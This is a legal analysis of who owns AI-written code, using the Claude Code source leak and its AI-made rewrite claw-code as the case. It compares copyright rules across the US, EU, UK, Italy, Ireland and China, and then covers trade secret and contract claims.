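How much copyright protection an author loses depends on how much of the work contains the unlawfully used material. Someone who translates a novel without permission gets no copyright in the translation, because the novel is present throughout. But the committee also said that the owner of a poetry anthology that includes one poem without permission can still sue someone who copies the whole book. Similarly, a programmer who writes 49 files and unlawfully ports one from a competitor keeps the copyright in the 49. If the programmer unlawfully ports all 50 and each contains protected expression from the competitor's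 code throughout, the programmer gets no copyright in any of them, like the translator.

This bar does not apply in two cases. First, the committee noted that a use without the owner's consent may still be lawful, for example as fair use, and that the new work can then have copyright. Second, section 103(a) applies only to material "in which copyright subsists". So if Claude wrote a module of Claude Code with no human expression in it, a programmer may rewrite it by hand and own the new wording, just as they could with a novel whose copyright had expired.

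### Who owns claw-code

According to Sigrid Jin's account on ultraworkers' project page, AI agents drove the whole session in which he rewrote Claude Code in Python, and agents also produced the Rust version. The objection to Anthropic's claim to Claude Code therefore applies even more strongly to his claim to the rewritten code, because Anthropic's engineers wrote most of the early versions of Claude Code themselves.

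Ownership differs from passage to passage. Where claw-code unlawfully keeps a comment that an Anthropic engineer wrote, Anthropic owns the comment and Jin owns nothing in that part. Where it reworks code that Claude wrote, section 103(a) doesn't bar copyright in the new version, but that version probably has no owner because Codex produced it. Jin and his collaborators own any original code or prose that they wrote themselves, as long as it is separate from unlawfully used material. OpenAI's terms don't change this, since they assign only whatever interest OpenAI had.

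Jin and Anthropic would each risk weakening their own position in a dispute over who owns the port. To claim it, Jin would have to argue that a person who directs coding agents is the legal author of their output, which is also Anthropic's best argument for owning Claude Code. If Anthropic replied that Codex wrote the port and nobody owns it, the next person Anthropic sued over the leak would quote that reply against its claim to Claude Code.

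The project's disclaimer of ownership covers only the original Claude Code source, so it doesn't settle who owns the port. The project offers the port under the MIT licence, as if someone had rights in it.

### Open-source licences on code that nobody owns

An open-source licence is permission from a copyright owner, usually with conditions. The MIT licence requires only that people keep its copyright notice and licence text. If nobody has a copyright in the code, people need no permission, and someone who deletes the notice does not infringe. The FSFE, which promotes free software in Europe, concludes that nobody has the right to apply licence terms to such code. This is right about copyright, but a person who agrees to the terms might still have a contract with the developer. Someone who copies a file from a third party's website usually hasn't agreed to any terms.

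Without copyright, the developer of an MIT-licensed program loses little, mainly the right to insist on credit. A copyleft licence such as the GPL depends much more on copyright, because it requires people who distribute modified versions to release their source code on the same terms. If Claude wrote a GPL-licensed module without human expression, a company could use it in a closed product without releasing any source code. But most real projects also contain code that people wrote, and a company that takes the whole program must follow the licence for those parts.

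The greater danger for people who use claw-code is that its licence may not cover everything in the program. Jin can license only his own rights, so the MIT licence does not give anyone permission to use Anthropic's expression. A company that put claw-code in a product would be liable for any protected text in the port, even if it relied on the licence in good faith, because copyright infringement does not require knowledge.

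### When the output copies someone else's code

A developer can run into the same problem without seeing leaked code. Models train on public code and sometimes reproduce passages of it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that output from its coding features, including Codex, "may be subject to third party licenses". The original programmer still owns such a passage, so OpenAI's assignment cannot transfer ownership of it to the user.

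If the passage comes from a GPL-licensed program, a company that ships it in closed software breaches the licence, and Evren notes that ignorance is no defence. The company's own code does not become open source as a result. The programmer can sue for infringement, and the company can then publish its source, replace the passage or negotiate a different licence. Evren says infringement requires "substantial verbatim reproduction", but closely paraphrasing code can also infringe, although verbatim copying is easier to find.

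Companies check for copied open-source code with scanners such as FOSSA, Snyk and Black Duck, which compare a program with a database of known code and list the licences of any matches. Evren reports that buyers now routinely ask for such a scan before they acquire a company. A clean result is useful but doesn't rule out copying, because a scanner can't recognize code missing from its database and may miss a passage that the model has reworded.

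The tool makers also take on some of the risk. Anthropic promises to defend commercial customers against claims that their authorized, paid use of Claude or its output infringes intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgment. The terms contain no exception for GPL violations, although Evren thinks they are excluded. A GPL author's infringement claim over unmodified output appears to be covered, but Anthropic would not pay to rewrite the customer's product. On the consumer plans, the indemnity clause requires the user to cover Anthropic's losses, although Evren describes those plans as offering narrower protection from Anthropic.

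The promises have exceptions that matter for anyone who edits AI-written code. Anthropic excludes a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes to the output. OpenAI's exclusion is broader and applies where the customer modified the output or combined it with other companies' products. A company that rewrites Codex's output by hand therefore has a stronger claim to own the code but may lose OpenAI's protection against other people's claims.

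OpenAI also excludes cases where the customer had no right to use the input or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Anyone who asks Codex to port leaked source code would have difficulty avoiding either exclusion.

### The records companies keep

In an October 2025 survey cited by Bloomberg Law, developers estimated that 42% of code is AI-generated or AI-assisted. A company with such code may have to show years later which parts its employees wrote. Law360 reports that businesses are documenting their engineers' work and relying more on trade secrets.

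Michael Justus, who wrote the Bloomberg Law article, suggests keeping notes, logs and labels on commits, the saved changes in a program's version history. Evren contrasts a commit message such as "Add rate limiting module" with one recording that the engineer restructured Claude's design and rewrote the error handling from scratch. Canella Camaiora suggests keeping specifications, relevant prompts, revisions and tests, along with contracts with collaborators and the licences for the tools. The contracts show how the company acquired each person's copyright, which records of the coding session cannot show.

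The most useful record is probably a copy of Claude's output from before and after a person changed it. An expert can compare the two and see which wording came from the engineer. A commit message is weaker evidence because it is only the engineer's description of the change, and it is weaker still if Claude wrote it. Some tools are supposed to label every line as human or AI-written, but Justus warns that their value as evidence is untested.

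Justus also thinks a record of rejected suggestions may be equally important. It can show that an engineer was paying attention and controlling the work. But rejecting four versions of a function adds no human expression to the fifth, so such a record would support a claim to the program's arrangement more than to the accepted code.

Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If it sues, the defendant can demand the logs, which may show that engineers accepted most files unchanged. A company without logs would avoid that evidence but have trouble proving that its employees wrote the passages it was suing over.

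## How the answer changes in Europe, Britain and China

People around the world copied and rewrote the leaked code, but American law governs only what they did in the United States. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, each country applies its own law to decide whether a work has copyright there and whether someone has infringed it. If a developer in Manchester downloads the leaked files, they make a copy in Britain, so British law applies to it. The common belief that AI output has no copyright comes largely from American cases, as Guadamuz points out.

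Members of the Berne Convention must generally treat foreign authors like their own, and a work can have copyright abroad even if it has none at home. Anthropic could therefore lose its claim to a module in California and still stop people from copying it in Britain. Members also cannot require registration to protect foreign works, so Anthropic could sue in London or Munich without a registration certificate.

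### The European Union

The EU's Software Directive of 2009 requires member states to protect a program if it is the "author's own intellectual creation", and allows no other test. According to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, a work must reflect its author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical needs do not count. The directive does not mention AI, but it is hard to see how code could meet this test without a human author. FSFE reports that in a 2024 survey by the Council of the EU, member states said that wholly AI-generated work has no copyright, but that partly generated work could have it if the human input was significant.

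In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), an earlier round of the dispute that later reached the Federal Circuit, the Court of Justice held that copyright does not cover a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files. World Programming had studied how SAS's software behaved, without access to its source code. Canella Camaiora's *AI-Generated Software* applies the same principle to AI-assisted code, where copyright covers how a solution is built and expressed. A European company may therefore build a coding agent that does everything Claude Code does.

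Claw-code is in a weaker position than World Programming's software because its developer, Sigrid Jin, started from Claude Code's source code. The Court said that someone who obtains the source code for a language or file format and uses it to create similar elements may be reproducing part of the program. The directive also gives the copyright owner control over translations and adaptations. EU law has no general fair use defence. People may study how a program runs, or decompile it to make other software work with it, but neither exception would excuse copying Anthropic's protected wording into a port. Anthropic would still need to show that a person wrote that wording.

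### What European courts have said about prompts

In February 2026 a local court in Munich (AG München) applied the EU test to three logos that a man had made with an image generator. It held in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026) that copyright protected none of them, so an acquaintance who had put them on his own website had not infringed.

The man had made the first logo, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it, from a two-line request for something simple but unusual. His prompt for the second, an envelope in front of a building, was 1,700 characters long, but it described the style in general terms and let the AI add other colours "if you deem them a good fit". The judge compared it to a written brief for a human designer. For the third, a handshake combined with a bell, the man picked one of four proposals and asked for several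 changes, such as a darker hand and a "more artistic" bell. The judge regarded these as minor adjustments, corrections of the AI's mistakes, or requests that left the design to the AI. Paying for the premium version made no difference.

The court accepted that a person can become an author through prompts, if the prompts' creative elements dominate the output so strongly that the whole is the person's own original creation. In principle, this is more generous than the U.S. Copyright Office's view that prompts alone do not give enough control with current technology. But an engineer who types "add a timeout to shell commands" would lose in Munich too. The engineer with the six-page specification would probably lose as well, because the specification mostly determined what the code had to do. The twelve messages it contained could still be protected, since the Court of Justice held in *Infopaq*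 (2009) that even an eleven-word extract can be protected if it expresses its author's intellectual creation.

The Munich ruling came from a local court, the lowest level of the German system, and does not bind other courts. The two men had argued about whether AI output can have copyright, and the judge suspected that they were suing partly out of academic interest. Potter Clarkson's *A German court rules that AI-generated designs do not benefit from copyright* asks whether another court might have accepted the repeated changes as creative. However, Taylor Wessing's *Once again no copyright protection for AI-generated output* (2026) notes that a Prague court had already refused copyright in 2023 for an image made from a general prompt.

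Wolters Kluwer's *The 'Prompter' as Copyright Author?* defends the Munich ruling by contrasting the logos with Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral. A computer arranged the window's 11,263 glass squares, but Richter chose the 72 colours, set the rules for mirroring the patterns, and changed squares where chance had produced shapes like numbers or faces. A Cologne appeals court treated the window as protected in 2025. Nobody disputed its copyright, so the commentary goes too far in inferring that German courts now regard the computer as a mere tool when an artist controls the framework. Richter's method is still a useful model for programmers. An engineer who decides the names, grouping and layout of a program before Claude writes it has a better argument for copyright than one who asks Claude to improve what it has written, provided those choices were creative and not technical.

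### Italy's law on AI-assisted works

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 amended the country's Copyright Act to protect human works "including where they are created with the aid of artificial intelligence tools", as long as they result from the author's intellectual work. The amendment does not define how much work is required. For software, time spent prompting probably does not count, because Italy must apply the Software Directive's test and may not add an easier one. Law 132 therefore allows copyright in programs written with AI, but does not extend it to code that a person merely requested.

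Canella Camaiora, an Italian law firm, lists contributions that could make a programmer the author of AI-assisted software, including designing the architecture, choosing between solutions, rewriting generated code, combining modules, testing and final review. Rewriting code and arranging modules in an original way fit the EU test well, but testing and review fit it badly because they add no wording. The firm cites no decision about AI-generated code, but it does cite a 2023 order in which Italy's Supreme Court said that using software does not automatically rule out copyright and that judges must examine what the person contributed.

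The firm's discussion of design documents is more useful to Anthropic. EU law treats preparatory design work as part of a program if a program can later result from it. In 2021 the Venice Court of Appeal held that such material must be technical enough for a programmer to start writing source code immediately. Documents that only explained what the program should achieve did not qualify. Under that test, the 60 lines of pseudocode in the earlier example would probably count as part of the program, but most of the six-page specification would not.

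### Britain and Ireland

Unlike American law, British law grants copyright in literary works, including programs, that a computer generates without a human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats as the author whoever made the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years. For works made with a general-purpose AI, the author will usually be whoever entered the prompt, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

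The person who made the arrangements for Claude Code would normally be an Anthropic engineer, and the company would own the copyright as the engineer's employer. Anthropic could also argue that it made the arrangements by supplying the model, the computers and the staff. In *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court held that the programmer of a video game, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. A toolmaker might cite that case to claim copyright in what its customers generate, although an engineer's request determines much more of the output than a player's button presses do. On either view, Anthropic would own the copyright in Claude Code.

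The rule would also cover loops in which one Claude instance prompts another, because the engineer who sets up such a loop has plausibly made the arrangements for creating the code. If section 9(3) works as written, copyright could protect nearly all 512,000 lines in Britain, except any too functional or commonplace to qualify. Copying a single file there could infringe, even if Claude wrote all of it.

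AI rewrites would be riskier in Britain for the same reason. The 1988 Act expressly treats converting a program into another computer language as a translation, which requires the owner's permission. A British court comparing claw-code with the leak might not have to set aside the AI-written parts first. But it would still have to disregard functionality, because English courts have followed the European ruling in *SAS*.

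The main doubt about section 9(3) is whether a work without a human author can be original. The section applies only to original works, and British courts now use the EU test, which requires a work to show its author's "personal touch". The UK government acknowledges that this test appears to contradict a rule for works without a human author. It thinks a court is unlikely to hold that the section never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. A judge could avoid the contradiction by asking only whether the computer had copied the code from elsewhere, but no court has settled what originality means for a work written entirely by a machine.

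The government proposed in March 2026 to abolish this protection while keeping copyright in AI-assisted works. Ministers in the 1980s had wanted the protection to encourage investment in AI, but the report argues that generated works are now so cheap to produce that the incentive may not be needed. Of the online respondents who answered the relevant questions, 78% opposed keeping the protection. OpenAI said that removing it would not affect the company, which claims no copyright in its models' output.

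Those figures are less relevant to software than they may seem, because most responses to the consultation came from the creative industries, and many respondents worried about competition from AI-generated art and text. Among those who answered a question about their own organisation, 41% expected the repeal to have a negative effect. A company whose product is mostly AI-written code has a reason to want the rule kept, even if few such companies took part.

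The government set no timetable for repeal, as Stephenson Harwood's *UK government publishes report and impact assessment on copyright* points out. In a letter dated 13 October 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that the government "has yet to set out what regulatory action it intends to take" (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The letter did not mention section 9(3). No further step towards repeal had been reported by early December 2026, so the section remained in force.

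Ireland has a similar rule in its Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000, with a term of 70 years from lawful publication. But the Software Directive binds Ireland and requires every protected program to be its author's own intellectual creation, so an Irish judge would have much less freedom than a British one to protect a program without a human author. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have rules like Britain's, which courts there have also barely tested.

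### China

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, but some of its courts have accepted prompting as authorship. In *Li v. Liu*, decided in November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait of a woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had designed and refined the image through several rounds of prompts and changes to the settings (Technology's Legal Edge, *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright*, 2025). According to CMS's *China*, the court held that he was the author because he had configured the model and selected the final picture. It also said he should clearly label the AI he had used. The U.S. Copyright Office came to the opposite conclusion about Jason Allen's 624 prompts.

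Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed similar reasoning, but judges became stricter in 2025 (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). That March, a court in Zhangjiagang refused copyright in three images of butterfly-shaped chairs. It distinguished between a person who uses AI as a tool for original work and one who contributes little to what the AI generates, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). An appeals court upheld the decision.

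After that case, a claimant needs records of how the work was made, and the claim is weaker if the same prompts do not produce the same result. Reproducibility is reasonable evidence of how much the prompts controlled, but that test would be hard to meet with a coding agent, which may respond differently to the same request and works on files that keep changing. Full session logs would be better evidence.

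The Beijing Internet Court required such records in September 2025. A claimant named Zhou had no original prompts and tried to recreate the process during the lawsuit, which the court rejected as an "after-the-fact simulation", according to SLW's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection*. Two months later, a Shanghai court refused to protect prompts that were unordered lists of common artistic terms, which it treated as ideas. That case, summarized in National Law Review, concerned alleged copying of the prompts themselves, so it doesn't decide who owns the output. A carefully written specification would have a better chance of protection than a list of keywords.

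These cases were all about images or prompts for them. Kangxin, a Chinese intellectual property firm, thinks the image rulings may be relevant to software and advises developers to document human intervention. It says there is no clear guidance on purely autonomous output. If Anthropic kept good logs, it might win protection in China for modules that engineers shaped over many rounds of instructions. Winning protection for those modules would be difficult in the United States. Even in China, Anthropic would probably not win protection for code that Claude wrote from a single sentence.

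China's software registry is stricter about AI than its courts. According to two regional software associations, a form introduced in March 2026 requires applicants to copy out by hand a pledge that a human developed the program without using AI to write code. A company that used Claude heavily to write its code could not honestly sign that pledge, though copyright in China does not depend on registration.

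Chinese courts' approach may also change. In April 2026 the Supreme People's Court announced a plan that covers the legal status of AI-generated content, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Implementation Plan for Judicial Protection* (2026). In September the government said it would refine the rules for such content by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (2026).

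### Code accepted unchanged, country by country

The table assumes that an engineer makes a short request and merges the code Claude returns without changing it.

| Jurisdiction | Test | Likely result | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Expression that a human originated | No copyright | High, though no court has ruled on code |
| European Union | Author's own intellectual creation, shown by free and creative choices | No copyright | Fairly high, though the Court of Justice has not ruled on AI output |
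| Italy | EU test; the program must result from the author's intellectual work | No copyright | Fairly high |
| United Kingdom | Original work; if no human author, whoever made the necessary arrangements is the author | Copyright, probably owned by the engineer's employer | Low, because of the originality problem and possible repeal |
| Ireland | Similar rule to Britain's, but subject to the EU test for programs | Probably no copyright | Low to moderate |
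| China | Original human intellectual input, proved by records | Probably no copyright | Moderate, because the rulings concern images |

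## Trade secrets and contracts as protection without a human author

A company can have a trade secret in code that no human wrote, because trade secret protection "doesn't require human authorship", according to wshoffner.dev. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets owners sue in federal court, covers technical and business information of every kind, including "programs, or codes", according to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The information must have economic value because competitors do not generally know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Act defines the owner as whoever has rightful title to the secret or a licence in it, and does not mention authors.

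Trade secret law does not require a human author because it protects research from unfair competitors, while copyright protects a person's expression. A rival who steals a formula does the same harm whether a chemist or a model found it. Trade secret law also covers methods and processes, which copyright does not. Before the leak, Anthropic could have had a trade secret in how Claude Code's memory works, even if Claude had devised it.

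Using AI can endanger secrecy in another way. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes a California case in which a woman developed her alleged secrets through ChatGPT. The court dismissed her claim because she had voluntarily disclosed them to OpenAI. Anthropic avoids this problem because it runs Claude itself. Its commercial customers should also be safer than she was, because Anthropic agrees to keep their inputs and outputs confidential and not to train on them.

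### What was secret before the leak

Anthropic could easily show that the source code had economic value. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) says that the leak gave competitors a detailed roadmap of unreleased features. The Innovation Attorney counts 44 feature flags, switches for features Anthropic had built but not yet released.

However, Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so every user already had the compact version. VentureBeat notes that anyone could extract all its text strings, including any prompts and on-screen messages. The DTSA does not protect information that competitors can readily ascertain by proper means, which include reverse engineering. The prompts and messages are therefore among Anthropic's weakest candidates for trade secret protection, although their English prose may be its best material for copyright. The internal comments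 are better candidates, as are any methods that an engineer would have needed weeks to work out from the compact code. AI tools that make such code readable will probably reduce the number of methods that qualify.

Anthropic would also have to identify the secret with reasonable specificity, a rule for which Venable cites *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings*, a 2020 Ninth Circuit decision. "All 512,000 lines" would not be specific enough. A description of how the agent chooses which notes to reload might be, but the defendant could then try to show that users had already worked out that method.

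### Whether Anthropic took reasonable measures

Anthropic meant to distribute only the compact version, and its terms prohibited reverse engineering. Both facts help the case for trade secret protection, since Gershenson and Pope expect courts to examine technical and contractual safeguards together (*Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic's record on releases is less helpful. An early version of Claude Code exposed its source in February 2025, and Nolan reports that Anthropic left close to 3,000 internal files publicly accessible just before the 2026 leak. Roy Paz, the outside researcher, told her that large companies usually have several checks before a release. Anthropic answered that nobody bypassed its normal safeguards, which could hurt it in court because it implies that those safeguards let the source map through. protect-computer.pages.dev quotes Boris Cherny saying that a manual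 step in the release "should have been better automated".

The Innovation Attorney argues that accidental publication through a public registry is a failure of reasonable measures. That is too strict, because the DTSA requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones, and has a clause for secrets acquired by accident. The 2026 leak is harder to excuse, however, because it came thirteen months after a similar mistake. Much would depend on what Anthropic changed after February 2025, and it had published no formal account of the 2026 leak by 8 April, according to Gregg and Koustenis.

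### Secrets acquired by accident or mistake

Most trade secret cases involve improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of secrecy. Downloading a package from a public registry is none of these. The Innovation Attorney infers that Anthropic has little recourse against people who got the code that way, but its account of the statute leaves out section 1839(5)(B)(iii). Under that clause, Anthropic would have to prove that:

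1. the person disclosed or used a trade secret without Anthropic's consent;
2. the person knew, or had reason to know, that it was a trade secret;
3. the person also knew, or had reason to know, that "knowledge of the trade secret had been acquired by accident or mistake"; and
4. the person knew these things before a "material change" in their own position.

Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer emails a confidential formula to the wrong address. The recipient does nothing wrong by opening the message, but becomes liable by selling the formula to a rival after realising what it is. Likewise, a developer who only downloaded and read Claude Code's source did not violate this clause, which covers only disclosure or use.

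The last condition protects people who rely on the information innocently. A developer might have installed version 2.1.88 as a routine update, concluded that Anthropic had made the program open source, and released a product based on it before learning of the mistake. The Act does not define a material change, but releasing a product is plausibly one.

Few people could say this about the leaked code, because most learned of it as a leak. Sigrid Jin called the files an "exposed snapshot". OpenClaude (2026), a project derived from Claude Code, states in its notice that the original source is "proprietary software". Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a programmer who used AI to rewrite the code wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. These statements are good evidence that these developers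 knew Anthropic had not meant to release the code.

A defendant could still argue that the wording covers the recipient of a misdirected email, who acquires a secret by accident, but not someone who reads about a leak and goes looking for the files. That person acquires them deliberately, and the only mistake is the owner's. Anthropic could answer that this reading would excuse the people who knew most about the mistake. The text fits either reading, though Anthropic's makes more sense of the requirement that the person know about the accident.

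A person could also know that the code had leaked without knowing that it was still secret. If the information was already generally known when the person used it, the first condition is not met, regardless of what the person knew.

### Whether publication ended the secret

The closest well-known precedent is *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), from the California Court of Appeal. The film industry protected DVDs with a scrambling system called CSS and gave the keys only to manufacturers who promised confidentiality. In October 1999, a program that unscrambled the discs, DeCSS, appeared online. Its author had apparently reverse-engineered a licensed company's software. The industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner and others who had reposted DeCSS.

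In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, the trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS, reasoning that otherwise anyone who took a secret could destroy it by posting it quickly and widely. In 2003, the Supreme Court of California held that the order was compatible with free speech if trade secret law justified it. The Court of Appeal then decided that trade secret law did not justify it. Hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS by the time the licensing body sued, and an order against disclosure cannot protect a secret that no longer exists.

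The court also rejected the argument that people are liable for reposting information simply because they know it came from a wrongdoer. In a widely reported case, nearly everyone knows this, so members of the public could become liable just by passing the information on. The same concern applies to people who knew that Anthropic had made a mistake.

Claude Code's source spread much faster than DeCSS. After two months, the licensing body had found DeCSS, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages. Anthropic's notice listed 97 repositories on the first day, and CPO Magazine reports that a post on X about the leak drew tens of millions of viewers within 24 hours. The operator of Gitlawb, a decentralized platform, has said it will not remove its copy. Anthropic's notices from March 2025 show that some of the early design had been public since that year. Anthropic had also published the code itself,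 whereas the film industry had never released CSS.

*Bunner* is a limited precedent because it concerned a preliminary order under California law, and the alleged wrong was improper means, not use of an accidental disclosure. The court said that posting information online does not necessarily end its secrecy if the posting is obscure or brief enough that competitors do not learn of it. Claude Code's source may therefore have stayed secret for a short time after Anthropic uploaded the package. Anthropic's strongest claim under the accident clause would be against someone who found the file in that interval, recognised the mistake and spread the code anyway. The court also discussed *Underwater Storage v. United States Rubber* (1966), in which the owner could still seek damages from the original wrongdoer after the secret became public.

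Anthropic sent its notice on the day of the leak, while the film industry's lawyers waited ten days after learning of DeCSS to start sending letters. Gregg and Koustenis count prompt action among the facts that strengthen a trade secret claim. But Venable warns companies not to "confuse takedown with recovery". Speed helps only if it keeps the information from competitors, and the first copies had spread within hours.

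Anthropic has a stronger trade secret claim to material that did not leak, such as the model weights, its server software and the logs of its engineers' sessions. Source code written since the leak can also be secret, and if Cherny was roughly right that most of the code base was less than a couple of months old, much of the current program never leaked. Constant rewriting weakens the copyright in Claude Code by removing human-written lines, but it also gives Anthropic new code to keep secret, although leaked methods that survive the rewriting remain public.

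If Anthropic could prove that a trade secret was misappropriated, it could recover its losses and the defendant's gains, or a reasonable royalty instead. A court can add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Anthropic would not have to register anything first, and it would have three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have done so.

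### What the licence and terms add

A contract can protect code that has no copyright and is no longer secret, but only against people who agreed to the contract. The licence file in Claude Code's public repository, quoted in Morph's *Is Claude Code Open Source?*, reserves all rights and makes use "subject to Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service". Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page had the same wording in August 2025. People who use Claude Code through a personal subscription are covered by the Consumer Terms instead.

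The Commercial Terms prohibit customers from using Anthropic's services to build a competing product and from trying to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". These restrictions predate the leak, since the reseller Carahsoft had a copy of the terms containing them by July 2025. The Consumer Terms, in force since October 2025, likewise prohibit using the services to develop competing products. They also prohibit decompiling the services or otherwise reducing them to human-readable form, except where the law forbids this restriction.

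These clauses only partly fit the leak. Opening a source map that Anthropic supplied is hardly reverse engineering. The ban on duplicating the services fits reposting or rewriting the code better, but only the Commercial Terms contain it. Jin used Claude Code heavily and had presumably accepted one set of terms. But he made claw-code with OpenAI's Codex, so Anthropic might not be able to show that he used its services to build a competitor.

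The confidentiality clause in the Commercial Terms does not help much either, because it excludes information that becomes public "through no fault of" the customer. A customer who first read the code in a GitHub mirror could rely on that exclusion. The current terms also rule out claims for lost profits and limit each side's liability for damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a customer who had paid $2,400 would owe at most that amount. Anthropic would gain more by suspending the account or seeking an order to stop the conduct.

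A stranger who downloads a mirror of Claude Code has probably not agreed to Anthropic's terms. The terms say that they take effect when a person first accesses the services, but saying so does not create an agreement. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court applying California law held that licence terms did not bind people who had downloaded free software, because they would have seen the terms only by scrolling below the download button. Someone who copies Claude Code from another user's GitHub page has had even less contact with Anthropic. A copyright notice in the files may be evidence that the person knew Anthropic claimed rights, but reading the notice does not amount to agreeing to a contract.

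Federal copyright law can override a contract claim that only repeats what copyright already covers, such as a claim that someone broke a promise not to copy. Courts disagree about how far this rule extends. A claim based on a promise not to use Claude to build a competing product is more likely to survive, because copyright law contains no such restriction.

### Three people who use the leaked code

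The table assumes that each person acted in the United States several weeks after the leak.

| Person | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts the complete source | Strongest claim, because the copy includes every human-written line | Weak, because the code was already widely available | Only if the person accepted Anthropic's terms |
| Publishes an AI rewrite | Good for the copy given to the AI tool; uncertain for the published program | Weak, though different wording would be no defence | Possible against a customer, but the clauses fit poorly |
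| Only learns from the code | None for using its methods | Weak, though this law can cover methods | Mainly if the person used Claude to build a competitor |

The rewrite in *Altai* did not infringe copyright, but the appeals court sent the trade secret claims back for further consideration. Gregg and Koustenis cite this to show that a trade secret claim does not depend on similar wording. If someone had stolen Claude Code's source from Anthropic's servers and had an AI rewrite it, that person could have misappropriated secrets even if the new program shared no lines with the original. Timing matters most for the trade secret claim against the maker of a rewrite. Claw-code's first version appeared within hours of the leak, so Anthropic would have a better argument against it than against a rewrite begun in May. The DTSA can also apply to a foreign developer if an act that furthered the misappropriation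 took place in the United States.

A competitor that only learns from the code may gain the most and faces the least legal risk. Copyright doesn't protect the methods, as Tech Policy Press notes, and trade secret law could have protected them only while they were secret. By now, the competitor could have learned many of them from published articles about the leak, and Anthropic would struggle to prove that they came from the code itself. If the competitor's engineers used Claude to write their rival agent, they may have breached Anthropic's terms, but that would be true even without the leak.

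Patents can protect methods, but they require a human inventor, as the Federal Circuit held in 2022 in another of Stephen Thaler's cases. If the leak first made a method public, Anthropic would also have to apply for an American patent on it within a year, by the end of March 2027.
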